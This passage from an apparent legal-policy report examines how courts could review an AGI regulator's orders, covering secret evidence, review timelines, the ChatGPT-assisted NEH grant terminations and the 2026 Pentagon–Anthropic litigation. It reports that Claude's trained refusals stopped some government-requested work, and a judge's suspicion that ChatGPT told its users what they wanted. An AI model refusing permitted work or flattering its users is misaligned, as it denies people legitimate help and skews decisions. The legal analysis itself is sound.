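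The Ninth Circuit relied on that last ground in 2010. Five men alleged that Jeppesen Dataplan, a flight-planning company, had knowingly helped the CIA move them to places where interrogators tortured them. The Justice Department intervened and claimed the privilege before the company had answered the complaint, according to JURIST's *Ninth Circuit dismisses CIA rendition suit on state secrets grounds* (2010). Eleven judges heard the case and dismissed it by one vote.

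The privilege can also cover information that is already public. In *United States v. Zubaydah* (2022), a prisoner at Guantánamo Bay wanted two former CIA contractors to testify for a Polish criminal inquiry into his treatment at a secret site. Although the European Court of Human Rights had already found that the site was in Poland, six justices ordered the dismissal of his application. They reasoned that the contractors' confirmation would amount to confirmation by the CIA and could damage foreign intelligence services' trust in the agency.

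A day later the Court decided a case in which members of Muslim communities claimed that the FBI had illegally surveilled them because of their religion. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 lets a judge examine the legality of some surveillance in private, and the Ninth Circuit held that this procedure displaced the state secrets privilege. The justices unanimously disagreed, partly because the Act never mentions the privilege, according to Justia's *Federal Bureau of Investigation v. Fazaga* (2022). The Congressional Research Service (2022) pointed out that the private procedure remains available in theory, but only if the government does not claim the privilege. If Congress wants judges to see an AGI authority's classified evidence, it should write that the review procedure replaces the privilege.

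If the Commission claimed the privilege over the tests behind its order, the order would probably fall, because the record would contain too little to support it. But the government's lawyers could argue that the tests provide a valid defence that secrecy prevents them from presenting, and ask the judge to dismiss the suit. If the judge agreed, the training run would stay halted, and the Commission could escape review of any order by basing it on secret evidence.

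The developer's best answer comes from *Reynolds*. Vinson noted that in a criminal case the government must either reveal its secret or drop the prosecution, and he declined to apply that rule where the government was only a defendant. The Commission would formally be a defendant, but it started the dispute by issuing the order, and a judge might well find that persuasive. The argument would be even stronger if the Commission sued the developer for penalties. However, in a 2011 dispute over a cancelled stealth aircraft, the Supreme Court left both sides where they stood, so neither could collect from the other.

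If researchers died in an accident at a secret government AGI laboratory, the facts would be almost the same as in *Reynolds*. Their families would ask for the accident report, and the department that ran the laboratory would decide whether to claim the state secrets privilege.

### Evidence that only the judge sees

Agencies defending their own orders usually give the secret evidence to the court *ex parte* and *in camera*, so the judge reads it in private and the opposing side does not see it. Congress wrote this procedure into the law on foreign terrorist organisations. When the Secretary of State designates a group, banks freeze its American funds and supporting it becomes a crime. The group can challenge the designation in the D.C. Circuit, where the government may file classified material for the judges alone.

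In a 1999 case, the People's Mojahedin, an Iranian opposition group, challenged its designation. The judges upheld it but explained that they could check only whether the information in front of the Secretary was enough, on its face, to support her conclusion, not whether it was true. The same court later gave designated groups some protection, holding in 2001 that due process requires notice and access to the unclassified evidence, and in 2010 that the Mojahedin should have had a chance to answer that evidence, according to Midpage's *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014).

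The D.C. Circuit extended this protection to ordinary business in *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Inv. in U.S.* (2014). Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, had bought four wind farm projects in Oregon close to a Navy training area. The committee of officials that screens foreign investment objected, and President Obama ordered Ralls to sell. As in *Webster v. Doe*, a statutory bar on judicial review did not stop the company's constitutional claim, according to Lawfare, a national security law site. The court held that the order had taken the company's property without due process. The government had to tell Ralls what it was doing, hand over the unclassified evidence and let the company rebut it, but it could withhold the classified evidence.

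A developer whose training run the Commission halted could claim at least the right to see the unclassified evidence. Even a bill like the FRONTIER Act, which would shield short provisional orders from review, would probably not defeat that claim. An applicant for a new licence is in a weaker position. Ralls won because it already owned the wind farms, whereas most foreign buyers notify the committee before they complete a purchase, as JD Supra noted. A company that does not yet have permission to train may have no property for due process to protect. A drafter who prefers licences to suspension orders should therefore include the right to see unclassified evidence in the statute.

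### The procedure for supply-chain orders

Congress has already written a detailed procedure for secret evidence about technology companies. It covers orders that exclude a supplier's products from federal purchasing because they pose a security risk. Anthropic invoked it in March 2026 (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Section 1327 of the U.S. Code's *Title 41—Public Contracts* gives the supplier 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit and allows no other route to court.

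The government must file everything the responsible official relied on. The company receives the unclassified part, with protection for anyone's trade secrets. Only the judges receive classified material, privileged law enforcement information and the results of foreign intelligence surveillance. These materials stay under seal and go back to the government when the case ends.

Some of this would suit an AI statute well, because the judges get the whole file and the company gets a defined share of it, but other parts would be bad for developers. The judges must set aside an order that lacks substantial support in the record "or in classified information submitted to the court", so apparently an order could survive on secret evidence alone. They may "in no event" release the secret material to the company, which seems to rule out showing even one page to a lawyer with a security clearance.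 The section also preserves every other privilege, so the government could still try to withhold a document from the judges. The scheme expires at the end of 2033.

### Ruling on the public record

In the TikTok litigation, the judges declined to rely on the secret evidence. A 2024 law would have shut TikTok out of the United States unless its Chinese parent company sold it, and the government defended the law partly with classified filings. TikTok asked the D.C. Circuit to exclude those filings or appoint a special master, an outsider who would handle the material for the court and limit the harm to TikTok. Lawfare reported that the judges upheld the law on the public filings alone, so they dismissed the request for a special master as moot.

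The Supreme Court did the same in a footnote to *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). TikTok argued that China was unlikely to demand its users' data, but the justices cited public evidence of China's long campaign to collect data on Americans and accepted the government's prediction that it might. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, was pleased that the Court had ignored the secret filings. He wrote that such evidence presents "obvious constitutional concerns" and suggested that Congress or the committee that drafts court rules consider the problem. At the hearing he had complained that the government gave opposing lawyers no way to see its evidence, although American allies often do, according to SAN's *Supreme Court justices express concern about ‘secret evidence’ in TikTok case*.

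Deciding on the public record alone is the fairest method for the company, and it gives officials a reason to declassify what they can. It worked in the TikTok case because the government had negotiated with the company for years and built up a large public file. The Court was also reviewing an Act of Congress, whose predictions it treats with substantial deference. A Commission that stopped a training run overnight might have only a few public pages, and a judge who refused to read anything else could lift a halt that the secret tests justified.

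British experience suggests that governments overestimate how much their secrets matter. In 2013 the UK Supreme Court held its first secret hearing, in a case about Treasury restrictions on Iran's Bank Mellat. The government had insisted that the judges needed to see the closed material, but they found that it made no difference and ruled for the bank.

### Ways to let someone answer

Several procedures fall between full disclosure and having a judge read the secret evidence alone. They differ mainly in who sees it and whom that person may talk to afterwards.

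Cleared counsel are the company's own lawyers, with security clearances. Since 2008, lawyers for Guantánamo prisoners have read classified evidence that they may not discuss with their clients. This arrangement is vulnerable because the executive decides who gets a clearance. In 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend clearances at several law firms whose work he objected to. Trial judges struck those orders down, but a developer in a dispute with the White House would still have reason to worry that its lawyers could lose their clearances.

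An unclassified summary goes to the company itself. American criminal courts have used such summaries since 1980, when Congress let judges replace a secret document with a summary if the defendant can still defend himself about as well. If no summary is adequate and the government still refuses to disclose the document, the judge can dismiss the charge. In a case about an Oregon charity whose assets the Treasury had frozen, the Ninth Circuit held that officials who use classified evidence should normally reduce the unfairness by providing a summary or giving a cleared lawyer access to the evidence. It also held that the Treasury's failure to do so had not changed the result.

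The court that approves foreign intelligence surveillance normally hears only the government. Since 2015 it has had a panel of outsiders with security clearances, known as *amici curiae* or friends of the court, and it appoints them when a case raises a new or significant legal question. They argue points of law and do not represent the person under surveillance. In 2018 the court agreed with much of their criticism of how the FBI searched intercepted messages for Americans' names, and an appeals panel upheld the ruling.

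Britain goes further by appointing a special advocate, a security-cleared barrister who attends the closed hearing and argues for the excluded person's interests. The advocate can talk to that person freely before reading the secret material, but needs permission afterwards.

*Home Secretary v AF (No 3)* (2009) concerned a terrorism suspect under a control order, which let ministers impose long curfews and other restrictions without a trial. The House of Lords, following the European Court of Human Rights, held that even with an advocate, AF had to be told enough about the allegations to give that advocate effective instructions, however strong the secret case against him. Lawyers call this the duty to disclose the gist. The Home Secretary revoked the order rather than tell him. Two years later, the UK Supreme Court refused to extend the duty to every civil case, in a claim by an immigration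 officer who had lost his security clearance. A company complaining about lost revenue might therefore be entitled to less disclosure than AF was.

The EU's Court of Justice took a different approach in *Kadi II*, a 2013 judgment. Yassin Kadi was a Saudi businessman whose assets the EU had frozen after the United Nations listed him as a supporter of al-Qaeda. The court held that the authorities must substantiate at least one of their reasons and show the court any evidence they want it to consider. The court then decides whether the need for secrecy is genuine. If secrecy is not justified and officials still refuse to disclose the evidence to the person concerned, the court disregards it. If secrecy is justified, the court can still give the evidence less weight because that person had no chance to answer it. Kadi won because the EU had produced nothing to support the allegations. American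 courts have no settled rule for discounting evidence that the affected party could not answer, and Congress could usefully adopt one for AI.

### How well special advocates work

The evidence is mixed and mostly comes from people inside the system, because the judgments that would show how often an advocate changed the result are secret. A House of Commons committee reported in 2005 that the advocates could not call witnesses and lacked the support of an ordinary legal team. In 2011 most of the advocates told the government that closed hearings were inherently unfair. A 2022 review for the government by Sir Duncan Ouseley, a retired judge, was more favourable, though he too thought the advocates needed better support.

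The best-known success came in 2006, partly by luck, when the same advocate acted in two deportation cases and noticed that the Security Service had given the two hearings inconsistent accounts of one false passport. Neither suspect could have discovered this, and neither could a judge who read only one file. This is a good argument for a small permanent team of advocates who would see every secret case an AGI authority brought and could notice if the Commission treated similar test results differently.

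The ban on consulting the client would do more harm in an AI case than in a terrorism case. A terrorism suspect can often say before the closed hearing where he was on a given date, but a developer can only help once it knows which test it has to answer. Its engineers would notice if the testers had used an early version of the model, or if a scoring program had counted refusals as successes, but a barrister reading the results alone would probably miss both. Cleared engineers from the company, allowed to see the test but not to take notes away, would be much more useful.

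### The Commission's classified tests

The developer owns the system and can test it, so it already knows much of what the file contains. This gives the Commission an advantage over the officials in *Ralls*. A gist could often be informative without revealing anything dangerous. It might state that the model gave correct advice on one step of growing a virus in 41 of 50 attempts, compared with 20 for specialists, while keeping the questions and answers secret.

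Intelligence about other people is harder to summarise. Suppose the Commission halted the run mainly because an informant reported that a foreign service was about to steal the model. Even a gist might expose the informant. Under *AF* the government would have to disclose the gist or give up the order, at least where a person's liberty was at stake. An American judge would probably read the report in private and defer. Congress could reasonably allow an order to rest on such evidence for a few weeks and require a gist before any renewal. That would give the developer time to improve its security and officials time to protect the source.

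The developer also has secrets to protect. To show that its safeguards work, it may have to reveal training methods that rivals would want, and its most valuable secret is the model's weights. Section 1327 protects trade secrets only in general terms. American judges have more specific tools from patent cases, where the other side's experts often inspect source code on a computer with no internet connection and may not copy it. The weights should never go into a court file, because anyone who copied them would have the model, and the federal judiciary admitted in August 2025 that hackers had been attacking its electronic filing system. Experts could instead run the disputed tests on the developer's own machines and give the judge the logs.

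### What a judge can check alone

A judge who reads the whole file in private can establish much without technical training. The judge can tell from the dates whether the staff wrote their analysis before or after the order, compare the public summary with the full report, see whether staff scientists disagreed, and look for the discussion of milder measures that *State Farm* requires. If the Commission must also file its decisions on similar systems, the judge can see whether it let a favoured company continue with worse results.

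The judge has to take other things on trust, because the file will not show whether officials left out a test they ran or whether an informant lied. The judge also cannot easily tell whether the tests predict real harm, though a neutral expert with a security clearance could help.

The surveillance court's experience is the best evidence of what goes wrong when nobody can answer the government's secret evidence. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to the Trump campaign. Several judges had approved those applications. The inspector general then checked a sample of other applications and found apparent errors in every file he could examine, although the Department later said that very few were serious. The judges could not notice the errors because the contrary evidence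 was in FBI files they had not seen.

The Commission's statute should therefore require officials to give the judge every test they ran on the system, including those that favored the developer, and require a named official to swear that the set is complete. An omission would then be grounds for cancelling the order. The inspector general found the FBI's errors by comparing the applications with the Bureau's own files. Judges seldom have time to do that, so someone outside the Commission would need the same access to its test logs.

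## Can courts keep up with fast or automated decisions?

A judge who finds a gap in the Commission's file can help the developer only by ruling while the halt is in force. Courts can decide within days or weeks whether an order should stay in force during a lawsuit, but they often take more than a year to decide whether it was lawful. An agency that automates its decisions can also make thousands of them, for reasons no official wrote, before anyone sues.

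### The first ruling

In *Nken v. Holder*, the leading case on stays, a citizen of Cameroon asked an appeals court to stop his deportation while it considered his case. Roberts (2009) repeated an old warning that "no court can make time stand still", so a ruling may come too late to help the person who wanted it. The Supreme Court held, 7–2, that the usual four factors for a stay governed his request, not a stricter test from immigration law. Under the two factors Roberts called most critical, an applicant must make a strong showing that he will win and must show that irreparable harm is likely, not merely possible. The other two, harm to others and the public interest, become a single question when the government is the opposing party.

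The first factor requires judges to predict the result of a case they have barely read. Lens (2019), in *Stays of Injunctive Relief Pending Appeal*, argues that the merits should not matter, because an applicant now has to nearly win the appeal to preserve the right to appeal. Her article is about court injunctions, but judges apply the same factors to agency orders. For an AI halt, her proposal would probably backfire, because judges who ignored the merits would compare $5 billion with a possible catastrophe, and the Commission would win every time it described one. The developer's main protection against exaggerated claims is that judges ask whether the evidence supports them.

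Developers routinely save copies of a model during training, so a halt of a few days costs money but destroys little work. A judge could sensibly leave the halt in place for a week, then expect a better explanation from the Commission as the losses grew. Section 705 of the APA also allows partial relief, so the judge could let the training run continue on isolated machines.

### Orders that take effect before a hearing

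Due process normally entitles people to a hearing before the government takes their property, but the Supreme Court has long made an exception for emergencies. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981) it upheld a law under which federal inspectors could immediately close a dangerous strip mine. Operators could ask for temporary relief, and officials had to answer within five days. Officials had reversed some closures on appeal, but the Court said that mistakes occur in any regulatory programme and that the procedure itself was fair.

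Aviation law has a more detailed timetable. If the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) revokes a pilot's or an airline's certificate, an appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, normally suspends the revocation. The FAA can prevent this by declaring an emergency. The certificate holder then has 48 hours to ask the Board to review that declaration, and the Board has five days to decide whether an emergency exists. The Board must decide the whole appeal within 60 days, and the losing side can go to court.

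Banking regulators can suspend a bank official who has been charged with certain crimes. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), the Supreme Court accepted a wait of up to 90 days for a hearing and a decision, partly because a grand jury had already found probable cause. Nobody outside the Commission would have checked a halt order in that way. Congress could add a similar check by requiring an independent laboratory to confirm the test results before a halt took effect or within days afterward.

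The table applies these periods to the developer in the running example, whose losses come to about $27 million a day if they build up evenly.

| Stage of review | Time since the order | Developer's loss by then |
|---|---|---|
| FAA model: ruling on whether there is an emergency | Up to 7 days | $0.2 billion |
| FRONTIER Act: end of the provisional order, which no court may review | 45 days | $1.2 billion |
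| FAA model: final decision by the Board | About 60 days | $1.6 billion |
| *Mallen*: longest wait for a decision | 90 days | $2.5 billion |
| Typical agency case in the D.C. Circuit | 17 months | $5 billion |

The aviation model seems the best of these for AI because a separate body checks the claim of urgency within a week, before arguments on the full case. Its weakness after *Slaughter* is that the president may be able to dismiss the members of both the regulator and the reviewing body. A court could do this check instead under a statutory deadline, though judges would have less technical help.

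### Appeals and the pace of AI

Federal appeals courts took a median of 13.7 months to decide agency cases on the merits in the year to September 2025, according to U.S. Courts' *Table B-4C* (2025). The Fifth Circuit took 8.5 months, the D.C. Circuit 17.1 and the Second Circuit 21.8. More than half of the 2,454 cases came from the Ninth Circuit, which hears many immigration appeals, so the national figure is a rough guide to how long a dispute over AI might take. In the D.C. Circuit, whose figure is more useful, the median wait was seven months for the agency side's last brief, another four for a hearing, and almost six more for the opinion.

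If the developer had to start in a trial court, it would wait longer. For appeals of all kinds, the median time from the first filing in the lower court to the appeals court's decision was 33.9 months, according to U.S. Courts' *Table B-4* (2025).

AI companies overtake one another much faster than courts decide cases. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many test results into one capabilities index, found that a model kept the lead for a median of about seven weeks. At that rate, the lead would change hands about ten times during a typical D.C. Circuit case and three or four times during a six-month halt. Each new leader may be only slightly better than the last. Still, if a developer won its case after 17 months, the system it had sought to train would probably be out of date.

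Judges can move faster, as they did in the 1952 steel seizure case, but that case raised almost entirely legal questions. TikTok's challenge is closer to an AI case because it involved technical and secret evidence. Even with a deadline approaching, the D.C. Circuit took seven months from the petition to its decision, and the Supreme Court then took about six weeks.

### When the halt ends first

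The Commission's six-month halt would therefore probably expire before judgment. The Commission would then ask the court to dismiss the suit as moot, because a federal court cannot decide a dispute once it can no longer give anyone relief. The exception for short disputes that are likely to recur has two parts. The first, that the dispute be too short for courts to finish reviewing, is easy to meet. In *Kingdomware Technologies v. United States* (2016), a case about government contracts, the Supreme Court treated two years as too short to complete judicial review.

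The second part requires a reasonable expectation that the same company will face the same action again. A frontier developer trains new models regularly, and the Commission would presumably test each of them, which helps the developer. But the Commission could argue that the next model would raise different facts. The developer should therefore focus on a question that would recur with any model, such as whether "catastrophic harm" includes economic losses. An argument that the testers misread one result would be much easier to dismiss.

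Different rules apply if the Commission lifts the halt early to avoid a ruling. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government removed a man from the No Fly List during his lawsuit over the listing and promised not to relist him based on the information it then had. The Supreme Court unanimously let the case continue because the promise did not rule out listing him again for the same reasons. Similarly, the Commission's announcement that it had lifted the halt should not be enough to end the developer's case.

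A claim for money does not become moot. The developer could argue that the halt took its property and seek compensation in the Court of Federal Claims, but its chances would be poor. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking.

### Relief for one company or for everyone

A court that moves quickly may still be able to help only the people who sued. *Trump v. CASA* (2025) came from three lawsuits in which trial judges had blocked President Trump's order restricting birthright citizenship across the whole country. According to SCOTUSblog, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that such universal injunctions probably exceed the power Congress has given federal courts. An injunction can protect a plaintiff completely, but it can help others only where that is unavoidable. Justice Barrett gave the example of a resident who wins an order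 to turn off a neighbour's loud music, which also gives the rest of the street some quiet.

*In CASA You Missed It* (Sohoni, 2026) reads the decision narrowly. Sohoni, who filed a brief supporting the challengers, notes that it left class actions, suits by states and associations, and APA remedies untouched, and hardly explained when narrower relief would be unworkable. Vacatur is the remedy that matters most for regulation, and Barrett wrote that the Court was not deciding whether the APA lets judges cancel a rule for everyone. Notice & Comment's *APA Vacatur and the Complete-Relief Principle* argues that her reasoning settled that question anyway, and that courts may vacate a rule only when the plaintiff cannot get complete relief otherwise. Courts have probably vacated tens of thousands of agency actions since 1946, according to the Congressional Research Service's *“Set Aside” and Vacatur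 Under the Administrative Procedure Act*, which expects the practice to attract more scrutiny. For now, courts can also still suspend a rule for everyone with a stay under section 705, according to Mondaq's *Another Court Rules CASA Does Not Limit Universal Relief*.

This matters little for the halt, which binds one company, but it would matter for a computing threshold. If a court could free only the developer that sued, that developer could train without a licence while its rivals waited for one. The rivals have good lawyers and would sue within days, so the advantage would be short, but small companies and universities might stay bound by a rule that a judge had found unlawful. The same limit would stop one trial judge from quickly removing a national safeguard for the whole industry, which is a benefit if an appeals court later finds the safeguard lawful.

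### The grants that ChatGPT classified

In April 2025 the government ended more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), worth over $100 million. In the 7 May trial court ruling *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, McMahon (2026) reconstructed how officials chose them. NEH staff had rated each grant for its connection to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and related subjects. Two members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House cost-cutting unit, then looked for more grants to end among those staff had marked not applicable.

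Justin Fox, a DOGE staff member, pasted short descriptions of NEH grants into ChatGPT. He asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and limited the answer to 120 characters. He did not define DEI and did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. ChatGPT answered yes for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany and for a history of how the plastics industry influenced building codes. Fox put these answers in the lists he sent to the NEH's acting chairman, who did not know where they came from. When the chairman objected to some of the terminations, the DOGE staff overruled him and sent the notices under his name.

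Judge McMahon found that 1,057 grants ended solely because of a DEI label, and the others because the previous administration had awarded them. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) attributes all the terminations to ChatGPT, but the ruling does not go that far. McMahon held the terminations unlawful because they punished viewpoints, discriminated by race, sex and other characteristics, and came from officials with no statutory power over the grants.

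The government tried to distance itself from ChatGPT by describing its answers as an intermediate step. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument" and noted that nobody could point to an instance in which Fox had disagreed with it and spared a grant.

Even this clear win came late. McMahon granted interim relief in 2025, but final judgment took 13 months, and by then the grant periods of at least four of the seven scholars who sued had ended. Her injunction cancelled the termination notices but did not order the government to pay anyone.

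### Reasons a court can test

The most useful part of this case for an AGI authority is the record. The government first gave the court 27 documents, none of which showed the selection criteria or mentioned AI. McMahon ordered it to complete the record and allowed the plaintiffs to question officials under oath, and about 3,700 more documents followed. The prompts and answers were in a spreadsheet. Ascher observes that such open evidence of motive is extremely rare in constitutional cases, and the automation produced it. An official who had skimmed the descriptions and typed "yes" or "no" would have left much less evidence.

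The ruling does not settle whether reasons written by a machine can satisfy the arbitrary-and-capricious test, because McMahon based her judgment on the Constitution and on DOGE's lack of power. The terminations would still have been unlawful if the two men had chosen the grants by hand. A Commission that used a model to sort test results would be acting within its statute and would not be punishing anyone's opinions, so a developer challenging it would have to rely on *State Farm*.

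That argument would depend on what officials did with the output. Courts have long accepted agencies' use of computer models, for example to predict air pollution, when the agency explains the models' assumptions and answers criticism of them. A language model has no short list of assumptions that an official chose and can defend, and its explanation of an answer may have little to do with what produced it. McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred what the DOGE staff wanted and supplied it.

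Human officials also hide their motives, though lawyers can cross-examine them, as they did Fox. A model cannot usefully testify, but it can run the same case again. An expert could change the developer's name in the file, or reverse the order of the test results, and see whether the recommendation changed, which no one can do with a commissioner. This works only if the Commission has kept the exact model version, prompts and settings. AI companies often update and withdraw their models, so Congress should require the Commission to preserve all of this as part of the administrative record, and to use only models it can preserve.

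### Letting AI systems do regulatory work

Caputo proposes to treat an AI system as courts treat an expert agency. Officials would delegate only specific tasks, under clear guiding principles, and would require the system to give reasons and consider public comments. For example, an AI system might research and propose the threshold at which a model needs full safety testing, but an accountable human would accept or reject it. Humans might still mostly decide some matters, such as critical risk thresholds and military uses. Caputo also hopes that tools for inspecting a model's internal workings could eventually reveal more about its reasons than anyone can learn about a human official's. He calls the analysis preliminary.

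Ascher sets a stricter limit. He thinks agencies can use language models to review literature, find weaknesses in drafts and even write legal analysis, but only where responsible officials can meaningfully check the result. This limit is plainly right for the NEH, since anyone could see that a Dutch house has nothing to do with DEI. It is harder to apply where automation would be most useful, such as monitoring thousands of data centres for signs of a dangerous training run. Officials could not check every alert in time, and no official might be able to confirm an alert that depended on subtle patterns.

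A workable compromise would let software impose a brief hold and make a person responsible for anything longer. The hold might lapse after 72 hours unless a named official signed an order with reasons, and a review like the FAA's would follow. The official would have to consider the case before signing. The NEH chairman's name was on every termination notice, but McMahon called it a fig leaf. A court could ask how long the official spent on each file and how often he had rejected the software's recommendation. An official who had approved 1,000 holds in a day without refusing one would have trouble showing that he had considered each of them.

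### Single decisions or patterns?

Lawsuits over single decisions work badly when an agency makes very many decisions. Suppose the Commission's software places 10,000 short holds a year on companies renting large amounts of computing power, and 2 per cent are mistakes. If one in 20 of the 200 wronged companies sues, ten cases a year reach different judges, and each judge sees what looks like an isolated error. A random check of 400 holds would estimate the error rate to within about 1.4 percentage points. Without checks, errors can become common, as they did in Michigan. From 2013 to 2015 the state's software accused people of unemployment fraud, often with no human involved. A later state review of about 22,000 such findings rejected 93 per cent.

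The APA makes it hard to sue over a pattern of decisions. In *Lujan v. National Wildlife Federation* (1990), conservationists challenged what they called a federal programme for opening up protected land, made up of about 1,250 separate decisions. Justice Scalia held that a programme is not an agency action, and that they had to contest particular decisions. Automation can link decisions that would otherwise be separate. McMahon certified the grant holders as a class because one small team had applied one process to all of them within days. The government objected that she would have to decide whether each grant really concerned DEI. She replied that the label's accuracy did not matter, because it ended the grant either way.

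Review after the event comes too late for those harmed by the first mistakes, and it needs many decisions to reveal a pattern of error. A handful of companies train the largest models, so the Commission might issue three or four major halts a year, too few for a statistical test to find bias. One wrong decision could cost billions or let a dangerous system through. Each halt therefore needs its own prompt review with full reasons. For the small automatic holds, Congress could require an independent audit of a random sample every few months and publication of the error rate, and allow affected companies to sue as a group if the rate exceeded a limit written into the statute.

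## How did courts review the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic?

In 2026 two federal courts reviewed the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic and reached opposite results. The Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, had labelled the company a supply-chain risk and barred its Claude models from military work. On 27 August a trial judge in California set aside the label the Department had issued under one statute. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld a parallel label issued under another. These cases are the best American evidence of how judges would treat an AGI authority, but they are an imperfect test because the Department was acting as a customer and its head answers to the president.

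### The contract dispute

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts, most of them undisputed, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

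In autumn 2025 the Department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself and that existing surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier. The Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, thought a supplier that reserved the right to forbid lawful uses would have a veto over military operations. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) makes the government's best argument, that commanders need to know in advance what a tool they depend on will do. Thayer works at a think tank that supports the administration's position and filed a brief for the government.

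On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. In a social media post the next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no military contractor could do any business with the company. He signed the formal determinations on 3 March.

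### Two definitions of risk

Hegseth used two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of them in different courts because suppliers' challenges under the newer one go directly to the D.C. Circuit. Both statutes require a written finding that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available", but they define supply-chain risk differently.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
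|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence law passed after a 2010 Senate report on cyberattacks | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they might do to the product | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
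| Effect on the product | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise degrade" | "surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" |
| Court and result | California, unlawful | D.C. Circuit, upheld 2–1 |

### The four-page file

The government's whole rationale in the California case was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract. He dated it 2 March, three days after Hegseth announced the decision. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the risk had grown as the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press.

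The technical claim soon failed. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. Anthropic's chief scientist and its head of public sector swore that the company cannot see, change or switch off a model once the Department has installed it. An installed model does not change by itself, and Anthropic can update it only by training a replacement, which the Department and its cloud providers test before approving. The government offered no evidence against this. Michael's second declaration, a week after his first, discussed only the risk of tampered updates, and government lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was not the Department's "true concern".

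They also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The only remaining reason to single out Anthropic was that the Department did not trust it, partly because of its public statements.

Lin ruled for Anthropic on several grounds:

- Statute. She read section 3252 as covering covert acts such as sabotage, and Anthropic had stated its limits openly. A supplier does not become an adversary by insisting on contract terms.
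- Procedure. The file repeated the words about less intrusive measures but never discussed any. Department regulations also required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, and Michael held a different post.
- Reasoning. Under *State Farm*, the explanation contradicted the evidence and ignored the alternatives. Lin also found it pretextual, relying on a 2019 case in which the Supreme Court rejected a contrived explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census.
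- Constitution. The government had punished Anthropic for its speech, and had given it no notice or chance to respond beforehand.

The government did not defend Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic and conceded that no statute authorised it. Anthropic lost its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin cancelled the designation and issued a permanent injunction after finding no sign that this would endanger national security. The Department could still stop buying Claude.

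### Evidence from outside the record

Lin considered evidence beyond the administrative record. The government had itself added two declarations that Michael wrote for the lawsuit. Lin admitted the declaration by Anthropic's head of public sector as background, because the record did not explain how the technology worked. The government argued that Anthropic should have sent that evidence to the Department. Lin replied that the company did not know the reasons for the designation until it had sued.

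Lin also admitted an email that Michael sent Anthropic on 4 March, the day after the determination, in which he wrote of the contract talks, "I think we are very close here". Courts in her circuit may look outside the record when a challenger shows signs that the agency acted in bad faith, and Michael had just called the company an unacceptable threat to national security. Lin wrote that she would have reached the same result without either document.

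This is encouraging for a developer who suspects favouritism or revenge, but officials made the task unusually easy. Trump had called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" in the post that announced the ban, and Michael had complained in his memorandum about the company's public statements. If officials had been more discreet, the file would have been about model updates, and a judge would have had far less reason to look beyond it. The government also filed the entire record in public, so secrecy was not an obstacle.

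### What "manipulate" means

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit rejected all of the company's challenges under the 2018 Act. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, began with Anthropic's admission that it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. These restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing work that government users requested. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad, and the Department could not be sure that the system would perform when needed.

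Anthropic argued that the words "sabotage" and "maliciously" show that the whole definition concerns people with bad motives. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) reports that the majority disagreed because "manipulate", which appears twice in the definition, does not always imply bad intent. On this reading, training a model to refuse requests manipulates its design. myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* quotes the majority as saying the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The two judges in the majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions".

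Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the Act does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply-chain risk (quoted in Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). At the hearing in May, she had called the Department's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*).

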